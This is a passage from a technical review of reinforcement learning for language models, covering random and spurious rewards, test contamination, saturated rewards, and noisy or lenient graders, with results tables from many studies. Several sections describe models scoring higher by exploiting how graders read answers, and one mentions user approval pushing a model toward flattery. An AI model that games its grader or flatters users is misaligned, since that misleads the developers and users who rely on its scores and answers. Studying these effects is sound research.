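Clipping clearly affects how varied a model's answers are. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on random rewards under different clipping limits, with three runs for each setting. Tightening the upper limit lowered policy entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it, as their theory predicts. With both limits at the usual 20%, entropy fell, as it also did in Llama and OLMo models. Chen and colleagues found that entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B also fell steadily with clipping but rose without it.

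Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy is what drives the gains from random rewards. The measurements count against this. Entropy fell in all three model families, but the accuracy gains appeared mostly in one. Chen and colleagues' model often improved while its entropy was rising. When they trained it with clipping on harder problems from past rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy wandered with little improvement. (Training that lowers entropy deliberately, with no other reward, is a separate case.)

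### Test questions the model had already seen

Another possible explanation is that the Qwen model had memorized test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of MATH-500 questions and checked whether they could write the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that can recite a question may also have seen its answer. If so, training could raise its score just by making it recite answers more readily, and even random rewards might do that.

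Wu and colleagues built a generator of new arithmetic problems to rule out memorization. Correct rewards produced sustained gains on these problems, but random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did not. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from spurious rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, but they still call the question open.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, altered the activity of particular layers and neurons and found evidence that middle layers retrieve a memorized answer and later layers adapt to what the middle layers supply. In these experiments, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the experiments are meant to show, because a model that had learned to use a skill better would also get some questions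 right that it had previously got wrong. They found smaller gains on a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, and tentatively attributed them to answer format or to ability the model already had but was not using.

Contamination probably explains much of the original result, but it doesn't adequately explain every gain reported since. *Mirage or Method* found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic problem, but on none of the others it tested. Mao and colleagues saw large gains in some runs on arithmetic problems they generated themselves. Those gains were erratic and often temporary, while Wu and colleagues were looking for steady improvement, so the two results conflict less directly than they seem to.

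### Whether stronger models suffer less

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. They tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. When trained on random rewards without clipping, it improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its updates grew out of control and its accuracy dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did not make similar gains.

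They take this as evidence against contamination, since a possibly contaminated Qwen model failed to improve and a Llama model did improve. But by their own account, both the Llama model's base version and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The comparison shows that having seen the test isn't enough to produce gains, but not that a model can improve without having seen it.

Their theoretical argument concerns the damage that wrong rewards do. Suppose a model writes G answers to a problem, of which n are correct. Measured against the group average, a perfect grader would give the correct answers a total reward of

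$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues define damage as the part of this total that is lost when rewards are random. With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Damage is therefore lower for a stronger model, and they conclude that such a model is more likely to improve.

However, the average damage equals the total push toward correct answers that a perfect grader would give. When 14 of 16 answers are correct, that total is only 1.75, and random rewards remove all of it on average. The remaining push toward correct answers therefore averages zero, for strong and weak models alike. The damage is also just as small for a model with only 2 correct answers out of 16 as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model's damage comes more from unrewarded correct answers than from rewarded wrong ones, but this doesn't change the total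 damage. The argument gives a good reason why strong models have smoother training curves, which Chen and colleagues also observed, but it doesn't explain why the curves go up.

### Scores that depend on how an answer looks

Some of the improvement may not be in mathematical ability. Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported substantially lower starting scores than the models' official releases or standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated original. Chandak and colleagues suspect that much of the training taught the models to handle the evaluation, for example by putting the answer where the checking program reads it. Better prompts and settings could have achieved that without training.

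Mao and colleagues later measured how large such effects can be. They noticed that some models answer an arithmetic question, then invent another one and keep writing until they run out of space. A scoring program that searches the whole text for the final number may pick one from the invented question. When the researchers scored only the first block of text, the score of one OLMo-3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) rose from 15.5% to 53% without any further training. Random updates could therefore raise a model's score by tens of percentage points just by stopping it from continuing past its first answer.

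Format doesn't explain every gain, and a score can hide a real gain as easily as it can show a false one. In one of the runs described below, the best model scored 86.5% under a lenient scorer but 0% under a strict one that required the answer on a specially marked line. Its sums were right, but it had stopped following the instruction about the marked line.

### One model at different ages

Qwen and Llama differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Mao and colleagues compared checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies from throughout its training. The model first learned from a broad collection of text, mostly from the web, and then from more carefully selected material in a shorter phase called mid-training. Mao and colleagues trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on generated arithmetic problems,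 with either correct or random rewards, and tested it on 200 problems held back from training.

They describe three stages. After 34 billion tokens (fragments of text), the model was "dormant," and neither kind of reward raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. By the end of the first phase of training, after 3,896 billion tokens, it was "receptive": correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The model reached the "autodidactic" stage after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, when random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended with accuracy between 59% and 77.5%.

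The transition from the first stage to the second doesn't show in the model's ordinary scores, so checkpoints with the same accuracy can respond very differently to training. Two checkpoints, at 462 and 839 billion tokens, both started at 3.5%. With correct rewards, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the later one reached 55%.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten points. OLMo-3 developed in a similar order, with large gains appearing later in mid-training. SmolLM2, a smaller model, never reached the third stage in the checkpoints tested. The timing in OLMo-2 also has a mundane explanation. Its mid-training material included grade-school arithmetic problems much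 like those in the experiment, so the model had just practiced the kind of task on which random rewards then helped it.

### Identical answers and identical coin tosses

A later checkpoint also writes better answers, so even this comparison leaves two possible explanations for its improvement. It may have better answers to learn from, or it may learn more from the same answers. Mao and colleagues separated the two with an unusually clean experiment.

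Mao and colleagues took the last checkpoint before mid-training and the first one after it began, and generated four answers from each to each of 500 problems. They then trained both checkpoints on the earlier one's answers and, in separate runs, on the later one's. Within each comparison, both checkpoints trained on the same texts with the same coin tosses, so the same wrong answers were rewarded for both. Each condition had 16 runs, with no clipping and no KL penalty. The medians below are calculated from the scores the paper lists for every run.

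| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Median after | Best run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 11.5% | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 19.0% | 57.0% |

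The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. The mistakes and rewards were the same for both checkpoints, so fewer rewarded mistakes can't explain the difference. This limits what Chen and colleagues' account can explain, although their theorem concerns models that train on their own fresh answers, a case the experiment doesn't test.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Mao and colleagues planned six tests before the main runs, and only one was significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, which used the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint changed more, by an average of 13.6 points in either direction compared with 1.8. None of the tests of improvement was significant.

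The results also depend on the scoring method. Mao and colleagues had chosen in advance a second scorer that ignored everything after the model began inventing a new question. By this measure, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's score to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it trained on, and raised the later one's to between 38% and 40%. The later checkpoint therefore improved under both scorers, and by more under the second. The earlier checkpoint, which seemed hardly to respond under the main scorer, declined sharply under the second.

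### The best run and the average run

The run in the table that rose from 13.5% to 80% when coin tosses alone decided its rewards is not typical of random rewards. Nine of the 16 runs in that condition ended below their starting score, and so did the median. Without the 80% run, the mean gain falls from 4.5 points to about 0.4. The scores vary so much that the standard error of the mean, its typical margin of error, is about 5 points, so a gain of 4.5 points can't be distinguished from no gain.

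Drift would produce this pattern, because random updates change each run differently and a few runs happen to improve. A reader who sees only those runs would conclude that the method works. Mao and colleagues' main set of experiments shows how strong this selection effect can be. It contains 96 runs with random rewards, eight from each of the twelve mid-training checkpoints. The best runs at each checkpoint gained an average of 37.5 points. The average gain across all 96 runs was 3.7 points, and 55 runs ended lower than they began.

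Picking the best run also uses the answer key, which random rewards were supposed to exclude. Mao and colleagues calculate that a choice among eight runs can carry at most three bits of information about the correct answers, but they point out that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

Luck in the choice of runs doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. When the later checkpoint trained on its own answers, 13 of 16 runs improved. The mean gain of 13.7 points is more than three times its standard error, and it remains above 11 points without the best run. Pure drift, in which gains and losses balance out on average, would rarely produce these results.

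Curvature can give updates that average to zero an average effect, as it does for entropy. For any smooth measure of behavior f, Mao and colleagues calculate that the expected change after one small step is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H\,C)$$

where η is the size of the step, H describes how f curves as the model's parameters change, and C describes the spread of the random updates. The trace, tr, combines the two into a single number. If f sits at the bottom of a valley, a step in any direction raises it. A model held back by one bad habit might be in such a valley, because almost any disturbance could break the habit. The later checkpoint did lose one habit. Before training, 93.5% of its answers contained a marker for the final answer, and afterwards only about half did, even though more of the answers were correct. Whether losing that habit caused the gain is a guess.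 Accuracy also changes in jumps, so the formula is a guide to the mechanism and can't predict the scores.

The same randomness that produces an accurate model can later make it inaccurate again. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached at least 50% accuracy in one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end.

### What the prompt contributes

Random rewards carry no information about the answers, but the model can still see from the prompts what kind of task it faces. To test how much this matters, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. One version kept the surrounding instructions to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the entire prompt was nonsense. They trained the last mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2 on each version in 32 runs and tested it on real arithmetic, where it had scored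 20.5% before this training.

With the instruction, half the runs ended more than ten points away from the starting score, and the best reached 68.5%. Without it, no run moved that far at any scheduled test. Training with the nonsense prompts changed the model's trained parameters about as much as training with the instruction did, but had little effect on its arithmetic.

The runs with the instruction changed more but got worse on average, ending at 17.5%, three points below the start. Eight of them finished at 5% or less. Runs on real arithmetic questions did no better, averaging 14%, and 15 of the 32 collapsed almost completely. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the instruction, because the pure nonsense excluded digits and words such as "solve," while the other strings could contain them.

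Results varied among the other models. Under the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's eight runs ended anywhere from 0% to 91.5%, with an average gain of 6.6 points. One Llama-3.1-8B run reached 64%, but the model lost 8.9 points on average.

Clay and colleagues (2026), cited by Mao and colleagues, ran a variation that is more relevant to chat assistants. They gave Qwen2.5-Math random rewards on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model barely improved on MATH and got worse on problems from another competition, the AMC. Random rewards seem to improve a model's mathematics mainly when it is working on math problems during training.

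### When good feedback gives way to noise

Most of these experiments use random rewards from the first step. In practice, approval is more likely to start out informative and become uninformative later. Mao and colleagues tested something close to this in a small experiment, giving the early mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2 correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450. Three of the five runs ended at 90.5%, 62% and 54%, far above their starting scores. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1% and 3%. Five runs can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can lose nearly everything it learned from correct rewards even when the later rewards don't favor wrong answers.

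Random rewards can therefore change a model a great deal, and the direction of the change depends on the model, the prompt and chance. These findings don't carry over to users who reward flattery. Mao and colleagues prove that under random rewards, replacing the answer key with any other would leave the range of possible training outcomes unchanged, because training never uses the key. This holds even if the key marks flattering answers instead of correct ones. If a model became more flattering in such an experiment, the cause would be chance or a side effect of the method, whereas a user who rewards compliments pushes the model toward flattery every time.

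## Training after the reward has reached its ceiling

Random rewards keep changing a model, whereas a model whose answers all earn full marks should in theory stop changing. In practice, models that earn full marks on nearly all their answers often keep changing, and sometimes improve, because they still fail on a few and because the reward is rarely the only thing that drives training.

### Two thousand steps on one problem

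In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most extreme test, using GRPO to train the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do every part except the last, taking the cube root of 2048. At each training step, the software sampled eight answers to each of 128 copies of the problem, for a total of 1,024 answers.

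The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on 1,209 different problems raised it to 35.9%.

Accuracy on the sail problem leveled off near 100% before step 100, but the test average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1540. In a run that used a geometry problem instead, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2000. These gains are probably slightly too high, because steps 1540 and 2000 are the checkpoints with the best averages on those same tests, out of about a hundred saved in each run.

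After about 1,400 steps of training on a single problem (1,800 for the geometry problem), the model surrounded the correct calculation for that problem with long stretches of multilingual gibberish. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the gibberish did not lower it. On test problems the model still wrote normal solutions, and at step 1,860 it scored 74% on MATH-500.

Other models stopped improving sooner. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.5 points on average from training on the sail problem, and in almost every setup it began to decline before step 200. A small Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 declined after about 100 steps of training on one problem.

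### What kept the model moving

With 1,024 answers per step, a model that is 99.9% accurate still fails about once per step, and GRPO gives a lone failure extra weight. Wang and colleagues found that the reward-driven part of the update stayed above zero well after step 100, which they attribute to these rare failures.

The failures continued partly because the training software adds an entropy term, which rewards varied answers. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time to see which mattered. One was weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step.

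| What drove the training | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0% |
| Entropy term only | 63.4% |
| Reward only | 71.8% |
| Reward and entropy term | 75.6% |
| All four | 74.8% |

(The model scored 36.0% before training. The 39.8% with nothing switched on comes from a difference in numerical precision.)

The reward alone accounts for most of the gain, but without the entropy term the model improved little after step 150, around the time it mastered the problem. Adding the term raised the final test average by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly during training raised it by another 0.8 points.

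Wang and colleagues conjecture that the entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of solving problems, while the reward penalizes any that fail on the one training problem. If so, a problem the model has already mastered would still be useful for testing new methods. The ablations fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The entropy term also worked without any reward. Training on that term alone raised the small Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 27.4 points in 20 steps. A larger Qwen model gained 6.2 points in 4 steps, and the Llama model gained 7.0 in 10. But as training continued, the small Qwen model's score fell to zero because its output had become random, as the theory predicts when nothing counteracts an entropy bonus. Anyone who stopped at step 20 would have seen a large improvement and might have credited it to whatever feedback the model was getting.

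Training toward randomness for 20 steps most likely improved the model's math score because the model had trouble finishing its answers. Before training, about 40% of its MATH-500 answers ended in repeated text, and only 60% put a final answer in the required box. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer that the grading program could read, right or wrong. That brought the score to 65.4%, close to the result for the entropy term alone, and they suspect that the entropy term also fixes the format. A little extra randomness might be enough to break a repeating loop, although they didn't test this.

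Format repair also explains much of the gain from the sail problem. The format reward reproduced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH-500, and 11.6 of the 17.4 gained on the six-test average. It doesn't explain the late gains, because the share of answers containing the box had reached 97.4% by step 60 and rose no further. Accuracy still rose from 69.8% at step 60 to 74.0% at step 1860, and a judging model that ignored the box gave nearly the same scores. The improvement after saturation was therefore about four points, on a test that a larger version of the same model could partly recite.

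### Starting from a mistake

Developers usually train a model on thousands of problems, and it solves a growing share of them. Kim and colleagues measured that share for the small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by sampling 128 answers to each of 7,500 training problems. The model never failed on 2,455 of the problems, and it failed between one and seven times on another 2,147.

Ordinary training on those 2,147 nearly solved problems barely raised the average score on five mathematics tests, from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on all 7,500 problems gave an average of 40.9%.

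One remedy, failure-prefix conditioning, makes the model start from one of its own mistakes. For each problem, the method takes one wrong answer and cuts it off at a point from which the model still reaches the right result about half the time. It adds this fragment to the question and has the model continue from there. About half the continuations are then correct, so nearly every group contains both correct and incorrect answers to compare.

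This raised the average to 44.5%, slightly above the 44.0% from training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems. A version that used less compute, cutting every wrong answer at its midpoint instead of searching for the best point, reached 44.3%. After the gains stopped, a second round with new mistakes added half a percentage point.

The method also made the model less influenced by the reasoning it was given, whether right or wrong. When Kim and colleagues supplied the first 30% of a wrong solution, accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the original model and 6.5 for the treated model. When they supplied the first 30% of a correct solution, accuracy rose by 20.0 points for the original model and 12.1 for the treated model. Training had taught the model to recover from wrong starts, but it apparently also led the model to abandon some correct ones.

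### Four places to intervene

A developer can also restore differences by changing the prompts, answers, rewards or advantages. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared all four in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They collected 4,300 mathematics problems that the model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, and trained two Qwen3 models on these problems alone. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

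| Changed part | Intervention | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| None | Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Prompts | Add irrelevant information | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Prompts | Rephrase | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Answers | Sample more randomly | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Answers | Add deliberately wrong answers | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Rewards | Add a reward model's score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
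| Rewards | Add a score for sound reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Rewards | Add a score for unusual approaches | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Advantages | Add three imaginary failures | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Adding deliberately wrong answers worked best. The software prompted the model for incorrect solutions and put two of them in each group with six ordinary answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the score by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, which are relative gains of 9.0% and 6.4%. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

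In the untreated run, ordinary GRPO raised the larger model's average by 3.0 points and its score on the 2025 AIME competition from 13.1% to 27.4%. Those are large gains from problems the model had supposedly mastered. Many of the problems were probably still useful for training, because a problem that a model solves 95% of the time has a two-in-three chance of passing a screen of eight answers and will still produce failures during training.

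But Kim and colleagues' problems also produced occasional failures, and ordinary training on them achieved almost nothing. The two studies used different models and weighted failures differently. Kim and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a lone failure among 16 answers gets an advantage of −0.94 instead of −3.87. The difference in weighting could explain part of the contrast, though nobody has tested this on the same data.

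The imaginary failures are most relevant to universal approval. The software adds a few zeros, with no text attached, to the list of rewards before computing the mean and spread. With three zeros, every real answer gets an advantage of about +0.58, so training reinforces whatever the model wrote, as it does when the baseline is too low.

This helped the smaller model. For the larger one, Yang and colleagues tried five versions with different numbers of zeros. All five did worse than ordinary GRPO, and three left the model below its starting score. With eight zeros, its score on the 2025 AIME fell to 3.7%. In these runs, rewarding every answer could do real damage unless the baseline cancelled the reward.

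Yang and colleagues also tried creating failures by changing only the final answer in correct solutions. This restores the same spread of rewards as the deliberately wrong solutions, yet the larger model's average fell to 33.4. The penalty applies to the entire text, nearly all of which is sound reasoning. Besides restoring a difference in reward, the low-scoring answers have to contain something the model should stop doing.

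### Keeping the answers varied

Another approach is to prevent answers from becoming alike. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "saturation" to mean that test scores stop rising, which can happen long before the reward reaches its maximum. In a GRPO run without this approach, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 75.2% on MATH-500 after 100,000 training samples and 76.6% after 400,000, while its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 9.9% to 9.4%.

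The software controls policy entropy by selecting which answers to train on. Reinforcing an answer the model already favors concentrates the model's probabilities, and penalizing such an answer spreads them out. The software therefore trains only on answers with negative advantages when entropy falls below a target range, and only on those with positive advantages when entropy rises above it.

The model reached 79.9% on MATH-500 and 16.2% on AIME after 400,000 samples with a target that declined steadily over the run. A fixed target worked until about 200,000 samples, after which entropy swung sharply and performance dropped. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's success, which had made failures so scarce that the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few answers. The method also can't make up for missing failures, because it has nothing to select when every answer in a group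 passes.

### When one of several rewards runs out

Developers often train a model on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. If one of them gives every answer the same score, it cancels out, and only the others affect what the model learns.

Suppose the software adds a correctness reward of 0 or 1 to a format score between 0 and 1. Four correct answers have format scores of 0.98, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.94. Their totals differ by only 0.04, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation turns that gap into advantages of +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The model now trains on format alone, at full strength, until it starts getting some answers wrong.

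A nearly saturated reward can also crowd out one that still has far to go. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, describe how this happens in GDPO, a variant that computes advantages for each reward separately before adding them. Keep the same format scores, but let the first two answers be wrong:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Rewards added first | Advantages added (GDPO) | Advantages reweighted |
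|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.98 | −0.96 | +0.73 | −0.41 |
| B | 0 | 0.94 | −1.04 | −1.58 | −0.53 |
| C | 1 | 0.94 | +1.00 | +0.42 | +0.47 |
| D | 1 | 0.94 | +1.00 | +0.42 | +0.47 |

Adding the rewards first works well here because the format gap is tiny compared with the gap between right and wrong. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale, so answer A gets +1.73 for its slightly better format and −1 for being wrong. Answer A therefore ends up with the highest advantage of the four, even though it is wrong.

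Wang, Chen and colleagues correct this by giving each reward the weight

$$\tilde{w} = w\,(1 - s)^{\gamma}$$

where w is the weight the developer chose, s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets how strongly saturation counts. In the example, format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.5. With γ = 1 and equal starting weights, format gets a weight of 0.05 and correctness 0.5. Answer A's total becomes 0.05 × 1.73 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.41, and the correct answers come out ahead. Their formula for the tipping point, ln(1.73)/ln(0.5/0.05), shows that any γ above about 0.24 turns A's advantage negative. (The method rescales the totals across the whole batch afterwards, which doesn't change their signs.)

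The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics tests, and length is in tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | 2024 AIME | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
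| Reweighted | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

Reweighting rescued the average score, though another adaptive method reached 47.4% at the same length and results vary by about two points between runs. On AIME, the hardest test, the model lost nearly half its accuracy even with reweighting, and most of it without. Writing short answers is easier than solving hard problems, and the model learned to be brief partly at the expense of solutions that needed more length.

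The formula also does not account for how important each reward is. If the correctness reward is near its ceiling, the formula lowers its weight, so rewards that can still rise have more influence on the model. That may be harmless if the other reward concerns format, but not if it concerns how much users enjoy the answer.

### When every answer fails

A group of eight failures gives GRPO as little training signal as a group of eight passes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied the all-failure case with a puzzle. The model sees a list of connections that form a star with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must find the path from the center to a given endpoint. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved the puzzle.

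None of the four training methods Prakash and Buvanesh tried worked either. One was plain Dr. GRPO, and the others came from research on scarce rewards. Two of the methods score the intermediate steps of a solution by how much they improve the chance of success, but when no attempt ever succeeds, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to judge the steps. About half the steps now got a nonzero score, but as with the imaginary failures, the model learned the wrong thing, and it often degenerated into repeating characters or words.

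Mixing easier puzzles into the training set solved the problem. When half the puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model learned those and then the hard ones, with no change to the training method. Puzzles that were too easy didn't help. After practicing on puzzles with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the larger ones before answering. A mixture of all the difficulties worked, so a developer doesn't have to guess the right one. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

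Training can change a model even when all its attempts fail. In two of the one-problem runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B almost never earned a reward, in the first because the answer key was wrong and in the second because the problem was too hard. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 18 points in the first run and 9 in the second. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute these gains to the entropy term.

*DAPO*'s filter discards any group of attempts that all earn the same reward, whether they all succeed or all fail. The remaining groups have more influence on training because the software no longer averages them with groups that contribute zero. But the filter can only keep groups in which the model's own attempts earn different rewards. It would discard nearly every group from the 2,455 problems on which Kim and colleagues saw no failure in 128 attempts, and on the ten-branch puzzle it would keep sampling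 indefinitely without finding a success.

If a model always succeeds, a developer can restore the missing contrast between right and wrong solutions by asking the model to write a wrong one. The developer has to bring in easier problems or outside examples if the model always fails, because it can't write a right solution on request.

### Full marks for a wrong answer

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or puzzles, accurate graders, and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The reward reaches its ceiling because the model has mastered the problems, so a rare failure is a real mistake, and giving it more weight is usually a good idea.

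When a user approves of nearly everything out of indifference, the rare rejections may have nothing to do with quality, and the same remedies could backfire. Failure-prefix conditioning would start the model from answers the user happened to reject and train it to steer away from them. The user would approve of deliberately wrong answers too, so adding them would not restore a difference in reward. The developer could score them zero regardless of the user's approval, but the useful information would then come from the developer.

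Wang, Yang and colleagues also varied the answer key in the one-problem experiment, which gives a small test of what happens when the reward reaches its ceiling but the model hasn't mastered the problem. The key gave the sail problem's answer as 12.8, although the cube root of 2048 is closer to 12.7. Correcting it made little difference (73.4% on MATH-500, against 74.8%). They then changed the key to 4, a wrong answer that the model occasionally gave. The model learned to answer 4 and its reward again reached the ceiling, but its best MATH-500 score was 57.0%. With a key so far off that the model never guessed it, and so never earned a reward, the best score was 64.4%. Rewarding a wrong answer therefore left the model worse at mathematics than giving no reward, though both runs beat the starting score of 36.0%, presumably through format repair.

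## Experiments with lenient and noisy graders

In most of the experiments so far, the grader was either accurate or useless. Real graders usually fall in between. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Test suites more often err by passing wrong programs, and language models acting as judges also tend to be too lenient. On MATH-500, one such judge approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50. A rule-based checker approved no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of about 0.90.

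A checker's settings can matter as much as its type. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests math checkers by rewriting the reference answer without changing its meaning, so every rejection is a proven error. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

The harm that grading errors do to a training run depends partly on how often they occur, but more on whether the model can learn to cause them.

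### Errors that strike at random

Rad and colleagues predicted that the sign of J decides the outcome. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversed a test suite's verdicts, with fixed probabilities for right and wrong programs. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

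| Wrong programs approved | Right programs rejected | J | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The further claim that noise only slows training is harder to judge, because the runs stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up. According to the same equations, they would not have caught up with a KL penalty, because the model then settles between its starting accuracy and perfect accuracy, and a lower J leaves it closer to the start.

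The collapse was also faster than the theory predicts. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that accuracy will change about a fifteenth as fast with the J = −0.1 grader as with the perfect grader, yet the model lost more points with the first than it gained with the second. Rad and colleagues suggest that answer length contributed. The training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, and a deteriorating model may write more of them, which would lower J further.

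On mathematics, some models tolerate much more noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed the grader's verdicts on randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers to those questions passed and right ones failed. Without reversals, the model's MATH-500 score rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), it still reached 72.0%. With 50% reversed (J = 0), the model didn't learn. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, while Gupta and Joshi read it as the result that theory predicts.

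The run with 40% reversals kept about 95% of the clean run's gain, whereas Rad and colleagues' model kept less than half at a slightly higher J. One reason may be that much of the gain on mathematics didn't depend on correct grading. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using stock phrases such as "we know that," without checking its answers, and its score peaked at 70.2% before declining because the model kept reconsidering finished answers until it ran out of space. They conclude that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them still teaches the model something useful. The starting score of 5% suggests that some of the gain also came from learning to finish answers and put them where the checker looks. The test is also questionable for Qwen models, since the math version of this model could complete more than half of its questions from memory.

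Llama-3.1-8B's score dropped to 0% when Lv and colleagues reversed the grading on 30% of questions, although that noise level gives a J of 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method* also concludes that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well it already handles the kind of task. So a developer can't determine a safe level of noise from J alone.

How the errors cluster also matters. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on whole questions because they expected reversing single answers to have little effect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, found that reversing single answers did more harm. Reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within two points of a clean run, but reversing 10% of single answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's arithmetic probably explains the difference. If all eight answers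 in a group are right, reversing all eight verdicts leaves them equal, so the model doesn't change, but reversing one creates a single failure, which GRPO weights heavily.

Reward models make errors that aren't random and are hard to control, so Lv and colleagues tested them separately. They trained the Qwen model on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, then had GPT-4o and human raters compare the results. The model trained with the 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% version by a net 25%. Accuracy may not explain all of the 25% gap, since the least accurate reward model also gave more uniform scores.

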